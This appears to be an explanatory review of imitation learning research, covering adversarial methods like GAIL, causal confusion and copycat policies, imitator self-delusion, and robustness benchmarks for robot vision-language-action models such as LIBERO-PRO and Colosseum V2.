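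Practice does not obviously need fewer demonstrations than cloning, either. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that, for a version that also learns how the environment works, the number needed grows with 1/ε in deterministic systems and 1/ε² in random ones, where ε is now the execution error. Foster and colleagues found the same rates for cloning deterministic and random demonstrators, respectively. Cloning has to fit the demonstrator's policy, while the adversarial method searches over possible rewards, so practice should help most when plausible rewards are simpler than the policy. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, cloning recovered the best policy in both environments once it had enough data, but on HalfCheetah a reward-matching method needed far less data.

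### Unstable training

The policy and the classifier both change during training, so each has to keep adapting to the other. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, this setup is very brittle when combined with reinforcement learning and works poorly in environments with complex images, such as Atari games. The post gives this as the reason behaviour cloning remains the most common method of imitation.

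Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show how sensitive GAIL can be. They trained it on three simplified Atari games, using ten demonstrations per game and keeping only every 20th step of each, and varied the technique that restrains the classifier. They also tested DAIL, a version that uses a different formula to turn the classifier's output into a reward. The table gives scores averaged over the three games, where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the demonstrator's.

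| Restraint on the classifier | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL's score ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, although the games, the demonstrations and the aim were the same throughout.

To find DAIL's formula, Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 candidates and trained policies with each. If x is the logarithm of the demonstrator's occupancy divided by the learner's, the winner was

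$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x) + 1]$$

where sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = −2, which they associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL still pays 18% of what it pays at a perfect match, and DAIL pays less than 1%. They suspect that GAIL's payments for poor behaviour make its training noisier. DAIL was better under only three of the five restraints, however, and it has no theoretical guarantee.

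Another option is to avoid adversarial training. IQ-Learn, described in the Stanford post, trains a single Q-function and calculates both the policy and the reward from it. According to the post, whose author helped develop the method, IQ-Learn reached human-level play on the Atari games tested using 20 demonstrations. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tuned a range of algorithms in the same set-up and recommended considering non-adversarial methods first. Chirra and colleagues describe the later evidence for such methods as mixed.

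### Classifiers that rely on irrelevant details

A classifier can use any difference between the learner and the demonstrator, including differences irrelevant to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the classifier can recognise the learner by its clumsy movements. Once the learner moves like the demonstrator, only irrelevant details distinguish them, so the classifier relies on those and its output stops being a useful reward.

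Żołna and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations. A strengthened version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200. When they added two more blocks that the robot could ignore, GAIL's score fell to about 30, while behaviour cloning did about as well as before. GAIL's classifier had memorised the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations. It identified those demonstrations with near certainty but misclassified 25 new human demonstrations as the learner's. The learner did much better when it practised from the recorded starting positions, because the classifier could no longer use them to tell its attempts from the demonstrations.

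General techniques for preventing memorisation cannot fully solve this, because the classifier needs the red block's position. Żołna and colleagues instead penalised the classifier for telling the demonstrator and the agent apart from the first ten frames of a run, when neither has done much yet. The score with the extra blocks rose to about 180. This remedy requires the designer to identify some observations that contain no information about the task.

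Irrelevant details can mislead behaviour cloning, but a classifier confused by them can also lead the learner into new situations. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) argues that the policy may settle in situations that involve no meaningful behaviour.

GAIL can train smoothly and still produce a poor agent. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which the player hits a ball with a peg, GAIL trained stably and its classifier was right only 55% to 60% of the time. Accuracy this close to guessing would normally suggest that the agent matched the demonstrator well, but the agent played badly. The classifier had learned that the demonstrator stays close to the ball, but it may also have told the two players apart by the size of their movements.

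### Whether adversarial imitation avoids an objective

*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) states that methods of this kind have no explicit objective function, meaning that nobody writes down what a good run is. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that GAIL, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, does not recover the demonstrator's reward function. On the three-place road, the perfect classifier eventually gives the same score to everything the demonstrator does, so its scores don't explain why the demonstrator avoids the field.

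During training, however, the policy maximises a numerical score, as in other reinforcement learning. The designer shapes that score by choosing what the classifier receives and how its output becomes a reward. The reward formula can give the agent a preference for longer or shorter runs that does not come from the demonstrations. GAIL's reward of −log D is never negative, so longer runs tend to earn more. Another common choice, log(1 − D), is never positive, so an agent can limit its negative reward by ending the run. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is probably why formulas with mostly negative rewards did badly on their games, where runs could end early.

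The score also depends on the environment in which the learner practises. Suppose the three-place road has no wind, but the learner can steer onto the verge. The demonstrator spent 9% of its steps on the verge, and a learner that keeps to the middle spends none there. GAIL would give a score of zero to the move onto the verge, which the demonstrator never made, but would score steering back far higher than driving in the middle. The learner could therefore raise its total score by leaving the road on purpose, whereas a clone would drive straight on. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem that adversarial methods can make a learner follow the demonstrator's trajectory in a situation where it is inappropriate.

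A high score therefore does not guarantee success at the task. *TAD* (2026), which uses a classifier to train one vision-language-action policy to imitate another, also distinguishes the learned score from the intended task.

Some developers combine the classifier with a stated objective. In *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026), a classifier gives a four-legged robot a "style" reward for moving like the recordings. The robot also receives hand-written rewards for following the commanded speed, lifting its feet high enough in the air and moving smoothly. With the demonstrations, the developers don't have to define a natural jump, but they still have to decide how much weight to give style relative to speed.

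## When the learner picks up the wrong cause of an action

A policy can predict a demonstrator's actions from something that did not cause them. It then does well on held-out recordings and badly when it acts, because its own actions break the link between that cue and the right response. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains the problem with a light on a car's dashboard.

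### The dashboard light

A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two cloned policies with identical networks receive the view from the driver's seat, but the dashboard is blacked out for one of them. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the policy without the dashboard view brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only if the light is already on.

Suppose the driver brakes six times during the two-minute drive, for four seconds each time, and each image shows the light as it was a tenth of a second earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes one error when each braking spell starts, because the light is still off, and another just after it ends, because the light is still on. That makes twelve errors in 1,200 decisions, so the policy agrees with the driver 99% of the time. But when the policy drives, the light is off at the start. The policy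 does not brake, so the light stays off and the car never slows down.

Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the driver was pressing the pedal in those too. In most supervised learning, a cue like the light would be harmless because it would stay just as informative after training, but here the policy's own actions control the light. Extra inputs can therefore make a clone worse, because it may learn an easier rule from them that fits the recordings nearly as well as the right one.

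De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations with the same networks, but gave one policy in each pair the demonstrator's previous action as well, either as an extra number or as a small digit in the corner of the screen. All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out recordings, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the digit had the lower held-out loss but earned less reward.

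Such a cue can be present without anyone adding it deliberately. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dequan Wang and others trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave one of them the car's recent path as an extra input. That policy predicted held-out driving better, with an error of 0.83 against 0.99, but drove worse. It covered about half the distance the other did, needed 2.9 interventions on average instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between tests, and the experiment doesn't show how the policy used the path. But ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because it would have raised the held-out error.

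The robot arms of Mandlekar and colleagues did worse when joint speeds were added to their input. A similar cue, rather than overfitting, may explain this, because a good deal about the last command a joint received can be inferred from its speed.

### Finding the cause by experiment

Statistical tests on the recordings often cannot identify the real cause of an action. A standard test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous situation and action are known. In MountainCar, the real causes are the car's position and speed, but both follow exactly from the previous position, speed and action, so they add nothing and the test would discard them. De Haan and colleagues estimated that these two causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of extra information about the action, while the irrelevant input carried 0.027.

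An experiment would settle the matter. Someone could switch the dashboard light on by hand and see that the driver does not brake. Since this is rarely practical, de Haan and colleagues experiment with the policy's inputs instead:

1. Train one network to act on any subset of the inputs, by hiding a random selection in each training example and telling the network which ones are missing.
2. Let the policy perform the task with one subset visible for the whole run, and record the total reward.
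3. Use the results so far to estimate how much each input helps or harms, and favour the helpful ones when choosing the next subset.
4. After enough runs, keep the subset that looks best.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets, but the third step needs only one weight per input. A second version uses the demonstrator instead of the reward. The algorithm looks for situations in which different subsets lead to conflicting actions, has the demonstrator choose an action in each, and keeps the subset whose actions best match those choices.

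On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version identified the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. GAIL did as well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 runs. The demonstrator version needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The reward version then matched a policy trained on compressed images without the digit on Pong and UpNDown. On Enduro it improved performance but did not match that policy. The demonstrator version did not work on any of the three games.

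The method relies on each input being either relevant or irrelevant. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained part of all three, the score fell from −137 to −145 with rewards and from −140 to −165 with labels. The version with the best results also needs a score for every run, which can be a single number at the end. Someone therefore has to define success, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

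### Copying the previous action

The dashboard light misleads a policy because it shows what the driver did a moment ago, and past observations can do the same. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only once, when the light changes, but if that policy is driving, the car never moves off.

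Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when a demonstrator's actions seldom change and the policy can work out the last action from its observations. Two successive camera images are often enough to infer that action. Using only one image would prevent copying, but it wouldn't show how fast the other cars are moving.

The experiments used six simulated control tasks in which the policy received joint positions but not speeds. To measure copying, a small network was trained to predict each action from the previous nine. The network's error was lower on the clone's runs than on the demonstrator's in all six tasks, by a factor of about three on HalfCheetah and eight on Hopper. Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to the demonstrator's tended to earn less reward. One Walker2d clone fell over because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah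 clones never started moving.

Their remedy trains a second network to guess the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that make the guess harder. The policy minimises

$$L = \ell(\hat a_t, a_t) - \alpha\,\ell(\hat a_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where â_t is the policy's action, a_t is the demonstrator's, â_{t−1} is the second network's guess at the previous action, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

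While the car waits at the red light, the previous action and the correct current action are the same, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. Wen and colleagues therefore give the second network the correct current action as well. Because that network already has the information the two actions share, the policy is trained to remove only what is specific to the previous action. A further penalty limits the total amount of information in the features.

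The table gives the average total reward on each task. The DAgger policies used 1,000 labels from the demonstrator, except on Humanoid, where they used 500,000.

| Task | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | With the remedy | DAgger | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
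| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |

Adding the second observation helped ordinary cloning on five of the six tasks, so extra history does not always hurt. The policies still copied too much, and the remedy outperformed them on all six tasks without new recordings or practice. On Humanoid, every method performed far worse than the demonstrator.

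A developer who used held-out error to choose between policies would have picked the wrong one. On Hopper, a version of the remedy without the limit on total information had more than ten times the held-out error of the ordinary clone, yet it scored 683 and the clone scored 293.

Wen and colleagues report that their method did not yet significantly improve results when the observations were images. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue and colleagues used a cruder remedy. Their game-playing agent did well on recordings but played badly until they hid its past actions from it. This had a small drawback in the racing game Need for Speed, where players shift into gear at some point during the countdown. Without its past actions, the agent cannot learn that a player who has not yet shifted becomes more likely to do so as the countdown runs out.

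### When the demonstrator knows something the learner cannot see

In the examples so far, the observations included the real cause of the action. When the cause is missing, hiding inputs cannot help. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an imitator can then draw false conclusions from its own behaviour.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the recordings show which box the demonstrator opened but not what it had been told. An imitator that reproduces the demonstrator's choices will open each box half the time.

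Say the imitator picks box 1. Before looking inside, it uses what it learned from the recordings to work out where the prize is. The demonstrator opens box 1 with a probability of 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opened 1}) = \frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12 + 0\times\tfrac12} = 1$$

This is the right conclusion about a box that the demonstrator opened. But the imitator picked at random, and would have picked box 1 with a probability of one half wherever the prize was. The correct calculation is

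$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{open 1})) = \frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\times\tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

The "do" marks an intervention, which means setting something oneself instead of observing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. Seeing that the sprinkler has been on for a long time is evidence about the time of year, because people use sprinklers more in some seasons than in others. But a farmer who turns it on as an experiment learns nothing about the season from seeing it run.

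The imitator's mistake, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion, can grow without any new evidence. If the demonstrator had chosen correctly only 90% of the time, picking box 1 once would raise the imitator's estimate to 90%, and picking it again without looking inside would raise it to almost 99%.

The mistake does more harm when the imitator could have learned from the results. Suppose the prize stays in the same box for ten rounds and each choice reveals what is inside. The demonstrator wins ten prizes. An imitator that treats its first choice as a guess switches boxes if it finds a frog, and wins 9.5 prizes on average. One that treats its first choice as proof of where the prize is keeps opening the same box and wins five on average. Yet this second policy fits the recordings perfectly, because the demonstrator also opened the same box in all ten rounds. The recordings also never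 show what to do after finding a frog, since the demonstrator never found one.

Similarly, drivers sometimes pull over because they hear a siren, and an ambulance then passes. A clone trained on silent video can learn only that drivers occasionally pull over and that an ambulance then passes. If it pulls over by chance, it may wait for an ambulance even though none is coming.

According to *Shaking the foundations*, the solution is to treat the agent's actions as interventions once it has chosen them, while still learning from what happens next. One way to train this is to have the demonstrator label the imitator's own runs, much as in DAgger. After the imitator finds a frog in box 1, the demonstrator gives box 2 as the answer, so the imitator learns to switch, though it still has to guess in the first round.

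The learner can use its own past actions without self-delusion if it sees everything that influenced both the demonstrator's actions and their results. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion not to significantly affect many practical tasks. The same mechanism may contribute to invented facts in text models, which take the text they have already generated as input.

### Whether larger models and more data help

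A larger dataset does not help the learner find a cause that the recordings leave out. If the cause is recorded, more data and a better network may help, because the right rule fits the recordings slightly better than the shortcut. In the two-minute drive, a policy that brakes for pedestrians gets all 1,200 decisions right, while one that relies on the light gets twelve wrong.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, first tested this on an artificial version of the braking problem. The network received five inputs: whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The demonstrator braked exactly when there was an obstacle. To measure what the network relied on, they calculated

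$$c = \log P(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log P(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

A network that brakes with 99% probability when only the obstacle is present and 1% when only the light is present scores about 4.6, while one that does the reverse scores −4.6. Adding layers made the score rise faster during training. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, although a weighted sum of the inputs would have solved the task. A policy can therefore fail to learn the right rule even when its network can represent it.

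They then trained game-playing agents with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights on up to about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours, of human play. These agents again received their own past actions as input. Yue and colleagues had found that this made the agents hold keys down for longer, as people do, but also led to pronounced causal confusion when there was little data.

The causality score measures how much an agent relied on the screen. The test gives each image a one-half chance of being replaced by an image from another scene in the same game, and leaves the past actions unchanged. The score is the size of the resulting change in the agent's predictions, so an agent that only copied its past actions would score zero. Scores generally rose with model size and the amount of data, but on the smallest dataset, of 30 million frames, larger models did not reliably score higher.

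Held-out loss improved as well. For the largest model, it followed the curve

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

where D is the number of frames. By this formula, going from 30 million frames to 500 million roughly halves the part of the loss that more data can remove. Better play was harder to detect. In a simple hovercraft race, the average lap time was 41.1 seconds for the smallest model and 36.8 for the largest. In a shooting game, hits scored minus hits taken rose only from 25.3 to 26.6, which is well within the variation between the 16 runs of each model.

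The results are good evidence that scale reduces copying of past actions in these games. They are weaker evidence about causal confusion in general, because any response to the images, right or wrong, raises the score. A driving policy that brakes for the dashboard light would also change its predictions if someone swapped the images. Larger models may also make more confident predictions, which could raise the score by itself.

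Liu, Sima and colleagues (October 2026) still found shortcuts in a large robot model. In *PerturBot*, they fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on demonstrations of picking up objects and placing them in containers. The model succeeded in 42% of 50 test cases. In separate trials designed to expose shortcuts, an object near the robot's wrist camera diverted it from its target 68% of the time. In 82% of another set of trials, the gripper closed on nothing and lifted anyway, a failure they call motor inertia. They also describe a language shortcut, in which a robot that has only picked up a bowl may grasp it when told to push it.

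Liu and colleagues argue that collecting more of the same demonstrations may not help. In successful recordings, the object that fills the wrist camera's view is always the right one, and a lift always follows when the gripper closes. The shortcut and the intended rule therefore lead to the same actions throughout, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. In the braking problem, by contrast, the recordings included moments when the light and the obstacle did not coincide. The two findings are compatible because more data can help only if they contain such exceptions.

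Liu and colleagues created some exceptions by editing the data. They inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path, so the recorded action remained correct. They also wrote more detailed instructions and added random and failed movements, labelled with what the robot was actually doing. Together, the three changes raised success to 84% and cut diversions to 20% and motor inertia to 24%. The distracting objects alone cut diversions to 36% but left motor inertia at 80%, while the extra movements alone cut motor inertia to 44%. Adding random noise to the inputs or dropping parts of them had little effect, with success at 44%. These figures come from one kind of task, and with 50 cases the margins of error on the success rates are 10 to 14 percentage points.

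They also propose a stricter test of what a policy relies on. It combines R, how much the policy's action changes after an edit that should make no difference, with S, how much of the required change it makes after an edit that should matter:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}$$

A policy that does not use its camera input scores 0, because S is 0. A policy also scores 0 if irrelevant edits change its action by as much as the size of the action itself, because R is then 1. A perfect policy would score 1. Scores rose from 0.28 to 0.62 for images, from 0.24 to 0.57 for language, and from 0.19 to 0.53 for movement.

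The lowest of the three final scores is for movement, which relabelled data can improve only to a limited extent. For example, to teach a robot to open its gripper and try again after closing on nothing, someone has to record a robot doing so.

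## What happens when the environment differs from the demonstrations

A cloned agent can reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes or because its environment changes. The road a car learned on may be repainted, diverted or covered in ice, or the passenger may ask for a different destination.

A policy has to respond differently to each of these four changes. When the appearance changes, such as through new colours or dimmer light, the right movements stay the same and the policy has to ignore the difference. When the layout changes, the goal stays the same, but the objects, walls or robot start somewhere else, so the movements have to change. When the dynamics change, the same action has a different effect. An icy road may look like a wet one, but steering that worked on the wet road no longer keeps the car on the icy one. When the task changes, the scene can look exactly as it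 did in the recordings but require a different action.

Some changes belong to more than one kind. Moving a camera, for example, leaves the room unchanged but shifts every object in the image. A policy that learned to choose movements based on positions in the image will then reach for the wrong place.

### Why a test in the same environment proves little

In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) passed a standard test with a policy that used no observations. They recorded one successful run of the hill-climbing task MountainCar and repeated its actions in 100 new runs. The average score was −104.9, slightly better than the recorded run's −106.5 and above the −110 needed to solve the task. The car's starting position varies so little that one sequence of actions keeps working.

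In a test on the one-legged robot Hopper, an agent that found the recorded situation closest to its current one and copied the demonstrator's action scored an average of 3,530, against the demonstrator's 3,536. Many studies of imitation use tasks like this one, where a high score is good evidence of accurate copying but weak evidence of a skill that would work elsewhere.

In the training environment, a policy that has learned a skill and one that has memorised a path can take the same actions, so more test runs there won't tell them apart. The tester has to change the environment so that the memorised path no longer works but the task can still be solved.

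*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests how well imitation learning methods cope when the environment differs from the demonstrations. A simulated robot pushes coloured shapes around a flat arena. All the demonstrations for a task come from one version of it, and the test versions change features such as the colours, the shapes, their positions or the robot's dynamics. The methods of the time overfitted heavily to the demonstrated version. Standard remedies, such as randomly altering the training images, made policies less sensitive to small visual differences but were not enough when a new version required substantially different behaviour.

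The main test in Gavenski and Rodrigues's benchmark, Labyrinth, changes only the maze's layout. The agent receives a picture of the whole maze and moves one square at a time from the bottom left to the top right. There are 100 five-by-five mazes for training and 100 others for the final test, and no arrangement of walls appears twice. The demonstrations follow the shortest route. A simple search program can solve any such maze, so an agent that had learned to find routes should do about equally well on both sets. The table gives the percentage of mazes that each agent solved.

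| Method | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37 | 2 |
| DAgger | 57 | 4 |
| GAIL | 61 | 3 |
| Behaviour cloning, ten times as much training | 100 | 34 |
| Behaviour cloning, stronger network | 100 | 53 |

DAgger let the policy act during training, but only in the training mazes, and this hardly improved its performance in new ones. The low scores in the first three rows may be partly due to too little training. But even the best policy, which solved every training maze, failed in nearly half of the new ones.

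The 53% may also overstate what this policy learned. Small mazes often share routes, and because the start and goal stay in the same corners, most correct moves are up or right. Gavenski and Rodrigues examined which training images the networks treated as most similar to a new one. In those images, the agent was often in a different place, but the walls around it looked similar. They conclude that better networks find better cues for the next move without learning to navigate.

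### Robots that repeat familiar movements

Developers of vision-language-action models often report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and many models succeed in more than 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, starting positions, instructions or surroundings in these tasks. Models that had scored above 90% fell to 0% in some of the altered versions. Some still made the usual grasping motion after the testers had replaced the target with an unrelated object.

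Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, report results for two of these changes. In one, the objects swap places while the instruction stays the same. In the other, the instruction names a different object in the same scene. Repeating the recorded movements fails in both cases. OpenVLA and π0, two earlier robot models, never succeeded. π0.5 succeeded in 21% of attempts on average when the objects swapped places, but in only 1% when the instruction named a different object.

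Xu and colleagues attribute such failures to an imbalance in the training data. A recording contains many different images and actions but only one instruction, so the network can often predict the action from the images alone. This is a form of causal confusion, and it goes unnoticed until someone gives a new instruction in a familiar scene.

APT first trains the part of the network that produces movements, using images and actions without any instructions. It then adds the instructions and trains the whole network. This raised average success to 27% when the objects swapped places and 28% when the target changed. LangForce, a method that pushes the policy to depend more on its instructions, reached 21% with new targets but only 7% with swapped objects. It responded to language better than π0.5 did but performed worse in a new layout.

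In a separate pick-and-place test, Xu and colleagues compared their model with and without the first stage of training. That stage raised the success rate from 88% to 98% with familiar objects, and from 34% to 58% with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks, including the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Changes to the camera angle and starting pose lowered success rates the most, and some models fell from about 95% to below 30%. Changes in wording made little difference, apparently because the models largely ignored the instructions.

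Newer models do better on this test. *MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.4% on LIBERO and 82.7% on LIBERO-Plus for a model that stores past observations and predicts how the scene will develop. However, LIBERO-Plus also supplies altered scenes for training, so a high score may come from a model that was trained on the same kinds of change it was tested on.

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained two models, ACT and π0.5, on 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms. A planning program supplied 100 demonstrations per task, all in unaltered scenes. They then tested the models under each of 18 changes separately and under all 18 together, with 200 attempts at each task under each condition.

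Neither model was reliable even without changes. ACT succeeded in 29% of attempts with one arm and 45% with two, while π0.5 succeeded in 21% with one arm and 13% with two. Visual changes reduced ACT's success by about 29% on average and π0.5's by 8% to 10%. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from a much larger vision network and from pretraining on images from the web.

Pretraining gave less protection against a new layout. When the objects started in random poses, ACT's success fell by 22% with one arm and 41% with two, while π0.5's fell by 13% and 51%. Morgan and colleagues call these starting poses a primary challenge for both models. Changes in object size did less harm and sometimes helped. For example, a bigger banana is easier to scoop up.

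With two arms, rewording the instruction cut π0.5's success rate by 64% relative to its usual rate. Substituting an instruction for another task cut it by 88%, and substituting random words cut it by 91%. ACT's success rate hardly changed, probably because it doesn't use the instruction. A policy looks robust in this test if it continues the original task when given an instruction for a different one, but a user would call that a failure. Only the reworded instruction tests language understanding, because it still describes the original task.

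To check whether the simulation resembled reality, Morgan and colleagues trained ACT on five of the tasks with a real arm. The simulation predicted the success rates only roughly. It was better at predicting how much each change would lower the success rate, with an average error of 12 percentage points after they adjusted for the success rate without changes. This check covered one model and seven conditions.

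### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 published models, all trained on LIBERO, on 270 new scenes. The scenes fall into six groups, each designed to test mainly one ability. About half the scenes, labelled familiar in the table, use the kinds of objects, layouts and instructions found in LIBERO, but the exact tasks are new. The unfamiliar scenes go beyond what LIBERO contains, for instance with new object categories or new combinations of steps. Each model made 50 attempts per scene, and the table shows the percentage that succeeded.

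| Ability tested | 12 models, familiar | 12 models, unfamiliar | π0.5, familiar | π0.5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 45.0 | 8.3 | 71.3 | 49.1 |
| Understanding instructions | 33.2 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 42.7 |
| Everyday knowledge | 40.5 | 7.9 | 67.8 | 46.4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 16.0 | 8.4 | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Choosing actions | 34.7 | 8.4 | 75.4 | 65.6 |
| Multi-step tasks | 28.1 | 2.8 | 55.4 | 22.0 |
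| Average | 32.9 | 7.2 | 64.1 | 45.5 |

Much of the drop in performance occurs in scenes that are still within the range of the training data. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% across the new scenes. Multi-step tasks had the lowest scores in unfamiliar scenes, where nine of the 12 models never completed one. Scores for recognising objects fell by the most percentage points, partly because they were the highest to begin with.

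π0.5 did far better than the others, although five of them are more than twice its size. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its varied training data may be one reason, but the models differ in many other ways and the test cannot isolate the cause.

Xiao and colleagues also disturbed the scenes without changing the task. They tested the two best models on 18 scenes, with one disturbance at a time, and measured the share of the models' usual success that remained. Altering the robot's starting state left between 14% and 89% of that success, depending on the size of the change. Adding random errors to the robot's actions, which is in effect a change in dynamics, left between 30% and 91%. Changes in diffuse lighting always left at least 92%.

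Combined disturbances reduced success much more. With both a different starting state and random action errors, the 12 models' success fell to an average of 17% of its usual level. With eight disturbances at once, including a larger object, a new background and a partly hidden view, it fell to 3%. Xiao and colleagues chose these combinations because they badly affected both of the best models, so the results show the effect of severe conditions rather than typical ones.

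A turn of the camera and a shift in a cup's position can't be measured in a common unit, so these benchmarks cannot show which kind of change is worst in general. Still, π0.5 usually performed better with new colours and lighting than with starting poses and requests that required different movements. Changes in dynamics have received less attention. *Colosseum V2*, for example, covers only rigid objects and does not model uncertain friction or the feel of contact.

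### Recording in more places

If demonstrations from one kitchen don't prepare a robot for another, the developer can record more in the first kitchen or record some in new ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place, and more than 15,000 tests on real robots.

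One study varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations separately. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, so each doubling reduced the remaining shortfall from perfect performance by about the same proportion. Adding demonstrations with the same objects and environments soon made little difference. This suggests that 50 demonstrations in each of 32 kitchens would prepare an agent for a new kitchen far better than 1,600 in one.

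With this approach, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for policies on two tasks to succeed about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. A likely reason is that varied demonstrations remove coincidences from the data, such as a cup that always stands beside the same blue kettle. The robots performed the same tasks in each new place, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle new requests or altered dynamics.

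Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, applied a similar idea to household robots. Its 2025 report on the model describes about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and images from the web. The company then had its robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

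The robot did better in new homes as the number of training homes grew. With about 100 training homes, it performed about as well as a comparison model that had also trained on data from the test homes. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a high score on LIBERO, but the developer chose the homes and tasks and ran the tests. The developer's later model, π*0.6, also folded laundry in real homes, but it had learned partly from its own attempts, so its success doesn't measure what imitation alone can do.

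π0.5 did much worse on *LIBERO-PRO* and *Colosseum V2* than in the company's tests, but the results are compatible because the benchmarks used versions of the model fine-tuned on a narrow set of simulated scenes. A model pretrained on data from many homes can still learn shortcuts when a developer fine-tunes it on recordings that all look alike.

Xiao and colleagues tried to improve π0.5 by training it on varied demonstrations. They started with 27 scenes in which all 12 models had failed, kept six for testing and trained on the other 21 plus 83 variants. They created the variants through changes such as moving objects by one to five centimetres, rewording instructions or adding steps. Success on the six held-out scenes rose by 72 percentage points.

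A second version of the model was trained on 225 scenes with four disturbances at once. On 11 held-out scenes, the share of its usual success that the model kept under such disturbances rose by 32 points. Training on LIBERO-Plus data, which changes one thing at a time, raised that share by only 11 points, despite using more successful recordings. Both test sets are small, and the training data targeted the same weaknesses and disturbances as the tests. The gains therefore show that varied data can help a policy handle similar scenes, but not that the policy will cope with a change nobody anticipated.

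### Agents that stop outside familiar conditions

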